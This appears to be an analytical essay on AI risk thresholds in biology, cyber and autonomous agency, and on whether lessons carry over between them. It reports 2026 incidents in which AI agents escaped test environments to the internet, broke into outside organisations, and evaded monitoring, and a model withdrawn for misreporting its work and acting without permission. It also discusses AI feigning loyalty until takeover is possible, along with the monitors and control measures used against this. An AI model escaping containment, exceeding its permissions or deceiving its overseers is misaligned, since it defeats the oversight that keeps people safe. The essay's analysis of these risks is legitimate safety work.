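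She argues that nobody can indefinitely keep such an ability from spreading, because the cost of building a model of a given standard falls quickly once the first has been built. The most advanced models will always need enormous computing power, so governments can keep track of who makes them. But a model that can help a novice to engineer smallpox remains just as dangerous when it is three years old and runs on a gaming computer. To stop anyone from getting it, governments would have to watch more and more people, and would still fail increasingly often. An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that nuclear nonproliferation was hugely expensive even though nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that made controls somewhat enforceable.

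Toner would use the buffer to improve cyber defences, screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and prepare to make vaccines quickly. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make a similar case for reducing the harm an ability does once it has spread. In the model, such measures lower f and u, whereas delaying a release mostly postpones the start of the higher risks.

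The measured lags are short, and even browser makers, who can send out fixes quickly, may not be fast enough. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. In biology, RAND expects some of the safeguards it recommends to take years to build and test. If a defence takes three years and the buffer lasts six months, work has to begin two and a half years before the first dangerous model exists.

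For this reason Toner wants better forecasts of dangerous abilities and modest delays to open release. There may still be time for some abilities. Guerra told Axios in August (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer for novices making known pathogens had already begun. She admits that her approach may fail if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years.

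Toner does not extend the argument to takeover by AI systems. An adaptation buffer exists because the first organisation to have a dangerous model is usually not the one that will misuse it. With takeover, the danger comes from the model itself and begins on the developer's own computers, before the model is released.

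## What one crossing can teach about the next

If no buffer protects people from a takeover by AI systems, they have to prepare for one using what they learned at earlier, safer thresholds. Transfer is how much the lessons from crossing one threshold lower the chance of failure at another. It depends first on what people can observe in each domain, which varies greatly.

### What people can observe

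Defenders get the most practice with cyber risks. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that in October 2026 governments and companies around the world rushed to patch two critical flaws that AI had helped to find in widely used technology. The British government also took some websites offline because of flaws in PHP, a programming language that many sites use. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reported no known successful attacks at the time. In cases like these, defenders often find out within days whether their response worked.

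Somebody still has to act on the information. In October OpenAI disclosed a flaw that its agents had found in Brotli, a common data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, before anyone knew the fault was a security problem, but no new version came out at the time. Defenders also learn a lot about ordinary break-ins from frequent attacks, but much less about an attack that destroys everyone's backups at once.

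Feedback in biology is slow and rare. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio says a jump in cyber ability is easy to detect, whereas detecting one in biology would typically take slow, expensive laboratory experiments. Steph Guerra of RAND adds that nobody can test the whole process, because that would mean letting someone build a biological weapon. Researchers instead test parts of it with harmless substitutes, as Hong and colleagues did, and have to guess how the parts fit together.

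Real attacks are too rare to supply the missing evidence. The 2025 expert survey produced two medians for the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic, 0.3% and 1.5%. A decade without such an epidemic has a probability of 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher, so observing one would hardly help anyone choose between the two rates.

Autonomous agency produces plenty of feedback, but some of it may be misleading. In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky compares testing a weak AI system with lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion. An honest borrower would repay the ten dollars, but so would a thief who wanted the billion. Similarly, a system that would take over if it could, but predicts that an attempt would fail, has a reason to behave exactly like a loyal one.

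Bad behaviour from a weak system is therefore more informative than good behaviour. Good behaviour is still some evidence of loyalty, because a disloyal system might give itself away by acting too soon or hiding its motives badly. But both mistakes become less likely as systems improve. OpenAI says its models get harder to monitor as they become more capable, and wants the first of its proposed shared limits on AI ability to depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models. So feedback about motives may be least reliable for the most capable systems, where people need it most.

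### Safeguards that carry over

Weight security is the simplest safeguard to carry over from one threshold to the next, because a model has only one set of weights. Anyone who steals them gets all of the model's abilities, including its knowledge of viruses, its hacking skill and its usefulness for AI research. Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025 mainly out of concern about biological and similar weapons, but the same measures also make it harder to steal a model for hacking.

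Incident reporting should carry over too, since a government can use the same office and deadlines for every domain. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed a single set of duties covering biological weapons, cyber operations, loss of control and automated research. Large developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, hire independent evaluators, and tell the government about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it.

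The definition of an incident determines which failures companies must report. Anthropic's covers stolen or maliciously altered weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only outside tests designed to produce such deception, and only if this demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in was probably the most instructive failure of the year, but nobody was hurt, so a company could argue that it did not have to report it. A rule that excluded near misses would leave out many failures that people could learn from without anyone being killed.

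Evaluation methods partly carry over from one domain to another. Testers in any domain can compare how people perform with and without AI, switch off a model's safeguards to see what it can do, and bring in outsiders to check the results. However, each domain needs its own test content, and a test measures a model's ability only if the model is trying.

Knowledge of motives is the hardest thing to carry over from one threshold to the next, even when the motives are human. Most hackers want money or secrets and need a working economy to enjoy either, so watching thousands of them teaches investigators little about the rare person who wants everyone dead. AI systems pose a further difficulty because nobody has observed one that could prevail against humans and knew that it could.

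### From biology to cyber and back

A two-step monitoring design has already spread from biology to the other two domains. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with its first High safeguards for biology, a fast classifier flagged conversations about biology and a slower model judged whether they were dangerous. In February 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex described the same two steps for cybersecurity. By August, the company was monitoring its own agents in a similar way. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect every token the model produces and send anything worrying to automated investigators. The system looks for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to get round safeguards.

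OpenAI followed a similar sequence for vetted access, announcing a programme for selected life scientists in August 2025 and one for security workers in February 2026.

Each risk needs different safeguards. Few people have a legitimate need for the most dangerous biological details, so a company can refuse such requests broadly. Broad refusals in cybersecurity would also block security staff, who routinely ask for much the same help as attackers. Monitoring autonomous agents is harder still, because a model in training might gradually learn to avoid whatever its monitors detect, while a user who meets a refusal can only rephrase the request. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that reward the model, so that training does not teach it to disguise its reasoning.

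Companies then applied some of what they had learned from cyber back to biology. At an event in June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry had benefited from seeing these abilities arrive in cyber first, and that the sciences would also need trusted access programmes. He thought these programmes could build on the rules drug companies already have for handling dangerous materials. Anthropic's Fable 5 had launched with filters that blocked many ordinary biology questions. Hindustan Times reports that the company cut these mistaken blocks by about 85% in August and gave vetted life scientists more access in September.

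Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab applies the same idea on a larger scale. The government announced it on 24 October in the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), and the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reprints the details. The lab will be an independent non-profit with operating freedom similar to the AI Security Institute's. OpenAI and Anthropic will give it trusted access to their models, which resembles the early access that Project Glasswing gave to defenders of important software. One of the lab's first tasks is to detect outbreaks earlier.

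Amodei's remark is direct evidence that at least one company applied what it saw in cyber to biology. The evidence that cyber influenced the lab is weaker, because OpenAI had started a biodefence programme in May and its vetted access began in biology. The lab may have come as much from that earlier biological work as from anything in cyber.

The lab can provide the same access for biological risks, but repairs would be slower because a vaccine takes much longer to produce than a software fix. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the Financial Times that scientists and policymakers were still "unprepared", but he also said there was no scientific consensus on the size of the risk.

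### What changed after the incidents of 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that ran code or used tools with a route to the internet, then let workloads resume one by one after checking them. It also introduced a rule that addresses the mistake made in June, when staff received an alert and let the test continue. The monitoring system should now raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Help Net Security reports that staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

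In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and an agent queried a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed it on 1 October with internet access blocked.

During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI wants developers to produce one before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* ("OpenAI proposes safety guidelines for frontier AI training") reports that several senior managers could each veto a run, and that training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. Developers would also record where they had used a model's output, for example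 to train or grade other models, so that they could undo the effects if the model turned out to be misaligned. These records would help when a model passes a fault to its successor without visible damage.

The proposal leaves out the use of models after training, whether inside or outside the company. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. An aviation regulator can draw on millions of earlier flights by similar aircraft, but AI developers have no comparable record for a model more capable than any before it.

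The same week, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI's tests succeeded in catching the problem, but whatever the company had learned from aligning GPT-6 Astra did not stop the next model from being worse. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. But OpenAI would not have the same commercial reason to hold back a model that deceived people in ways they liked.

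Anthropic also slowed down. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These steps addressed the immediate cause, since its own models had broken into outside organisations during badly configured tests. In November it announced a longer delay to the first stage of training its next models. This delay was not a response to any particular incident, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that outside evaluators have begun working inside the company.

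Anthropic now also waits 14 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Two weeks might be too short, since in the July incident OpenAI took three weeks to notice its agents on the internet and shut down the last of them.

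Governments have mostly relied on promises. On 29 September the leaders of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes as four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can still influence what people later regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

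On 3 December, the companies that signed the accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have an independent board committee to review compliance by then. None of these deadlines has passed yet. The controls are meant partly to stop models from accessing technical systems in unexpected ways, as happened in July.

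### Whether OpenAI learned in time

The September incident shows that OpenAI had learned something from July, but not enough. In July its agents were at large for days before the company knew they were responsible. In September it contained the incident, disclosed it and stopped its most important training within about a week.

Prevention was worse, and the time that good engineering takes probably doesn't excuse it. In August many workloads were still waiting to move to more secure environments, but they were supposed to stay paused until they moved, so a run that was active in September had presumably passed OpenAI's checks. If so, the checks missed a configuration error.

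OpenAI seems to have learned about particular routes to the internet before it learned the general lesson. In July its agents got out again a day after staff had fixed the known faults and restarted the tests, and in September a model found another route. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI concludes that it should train frontier models with no live internet access. It could have drawn that lesson in July but did not act on it until October, and in the meantime it released GPT-6 Astra and prepared a successor.

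"Not learned in time" is therefore more accurate, though it is a weak defence. A commenter on *Irretrievability* describes the whole problem as one of control, in which a system goes off course faster than its operators can correct it. On this view, learning the right lesson three months late can be as bad as never learning it. OpenAI's delay was tolerable because the agents did little damage.

The newer safeguards may also have faults. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research systems, and they have found previously unknown flaws. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

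### The Maginot Line

Yudkowsky's essay of May 2026 predates these incidents, but it contains the best argument against taking comfort from them. From 1929 France built the Maginot Line, an expensive chain of forts along most of its borders, based on the lessons of the First World War. Yudkowsky thinks the forts would easily have won that war. The planners left a gap at the Ardennes, a forest they expected to delay a German army for at least three days and probably a week, long enough to bring up French troops. In 1940 the Germans got through faster than that, and France fell.

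He then imagines a French official in 1929 who denies that the country has only one try. The official argues that French soldiers will fight German soldiers many times, and that France will not fall whenever a French soldier dies. France also has experience from the last war, in the official's view, and will learn more as the enemy advances one battalion at a time. Yudkowsky calls this a fallacy of composition. A country can lose a war only once, even if the war contains thousands of battles it could survive losing. A gradual invasion doesn't help much if the defenders have no time to rebuild their forts between the first battalion and the second.

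Experience also made things worse in one respect, by leaving the generals confident in false beliefs. The measures of late 2026 carry a similar risk. They largely address agents that escape test environments, because that is what went wrong, but the next serious failure may not involve a test environment.

The comparison understates the danger in one respect, because other countries liberated France four years later and nobody outside humanity would do the same for us. On the other hand, Germany also had a single try, as a commenter on the essay observed, and its plan worked. The example shows that a first try can fail despite careful preparation, but not how often that happens.

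### The replies

One commenter on the essay collected earlier statements by Christiano, Marks and Carlsmith as examples of the view Yudkowsky was attacking. Christiano's and Marks's statements date from 2022 and Carlsmith's from 2024, so none was written in reply to the essay. Christiano predicted that developers would learn a lot from trial and error. Marks thought Yudkowsky's talk of a first critical try played down the importance of such learning, and that AI systems might start to deceive people before they were any good at it. Carlsmith made the more modest point that people can still learn from failures that are not existential, for instance by catching an AI system attempting a takeover and studying what went wrong.

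The commenter objected that all this misses the point. Yudkowsky accepts that people learn from weaker systems, but doubts that they learn enough. If Alice asks whether the gallery will sell enough paintings to pay the rent, telling her that selling paintings brings in money doesn't answer her question. This seems correct as a defence of Yudkowsky, but it also turns a dramatic disagreement into one about how much people learn from weaker systems.

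Marks then answered the essay directly. He expects preparation with weaker systems to matter so much that ignoring it would make any forecast of catastrophe substantially worse. By preparation he means research on alignment and control, strengthening the world's defences, and getting AI systems to do useful safety work. How much this helps depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how closely those systems resemble the later ones. He complains that Yudkowsky describes many ways preparation can fail but doesn't address the best reasons to expect it to work.

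A commenter whom Marks calls Ryan offered an argument for optimism. If a dangerous kind of misalignment appears early, people can study it while the systems are weak, and if it appears late, they can use the earlier, well-behaved systems to do much of the safety work first. The argument is weakest if misalignment appears early but stays hidden, because people would then hand the safety work to systems they shouldn't trust. Ryan grants that lessons from early cases might not transfer. He says the dispute is about how much transfers, and that Yudkowsky's essay contains no argument that could settle that.

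That is a little unfair to Yudkowsky, who does give a reason for expecting the amount to be small. People can only experiment safely on systems that can't kill everyone, so every safe experiment differs in at least one way from running a system that can. Another commenter thought the two sides also disagree about how many such differences people can survive. Yudkowsky thinks one would probably be fatal, whereas optimists expect most to be harmless.

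### What the objection defeats

The objection defeats any argument that only counts the episodes people have survived. People have lived through GPT-6 Astra's release, the Hugging Face break-in and a series of open-weight models, but none of these involved a system that could have taken over the world. Ten more such episodes would give people more practice but wouldn't show how a system behaves when it could take over. The objection also defeats the idea that gradual progress guarantees time to adapt, and September is a small example of progress that didn't.

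The argument is much weaker as a claim that little transfers, and its strength varies by domain. A virus does not change its behavior when observed and a power station does not plan, so the argument about the ten-dollar loan hardly applies to pathogens or broken machines. It does apply to a human attacker who is waiting for an opportunity. In biology, the more relevant danger is preparing for the wrong threat. Britain's official COVID-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic because its plans concentrated on influenza.

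The objection is strongest for autonomous agency, but some safeguards still apply there. Limiting a system's access, protecting its weights and being able to switch it off all reduce the danger, even if nobody knows the system's motives. Developers can practise these safeguards on weaker systems. They can't assume that a barrier that contains one model will contain the next, because their models keep finding new ways through, so the habit of testing barriers carries over more than the barriers themselves.

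One commenter said it would be important evidence if safety staff at the leading companies thought they learned a great deal from one model to the next. Their predictions would be better evidence. Before training a model, they could write down how often they expect it to deceive users, exceed its permissions or recognise a test, then compare the forecast with the results. Anyone who assumed that GPT-6.1 Astra would be at least as honest as GPT-6 Astra would have been wrong. If developers' forecasts became accurate over several generations, there would be some reason to trust them about the next model, though they could still be wrong about the first system able to take over.
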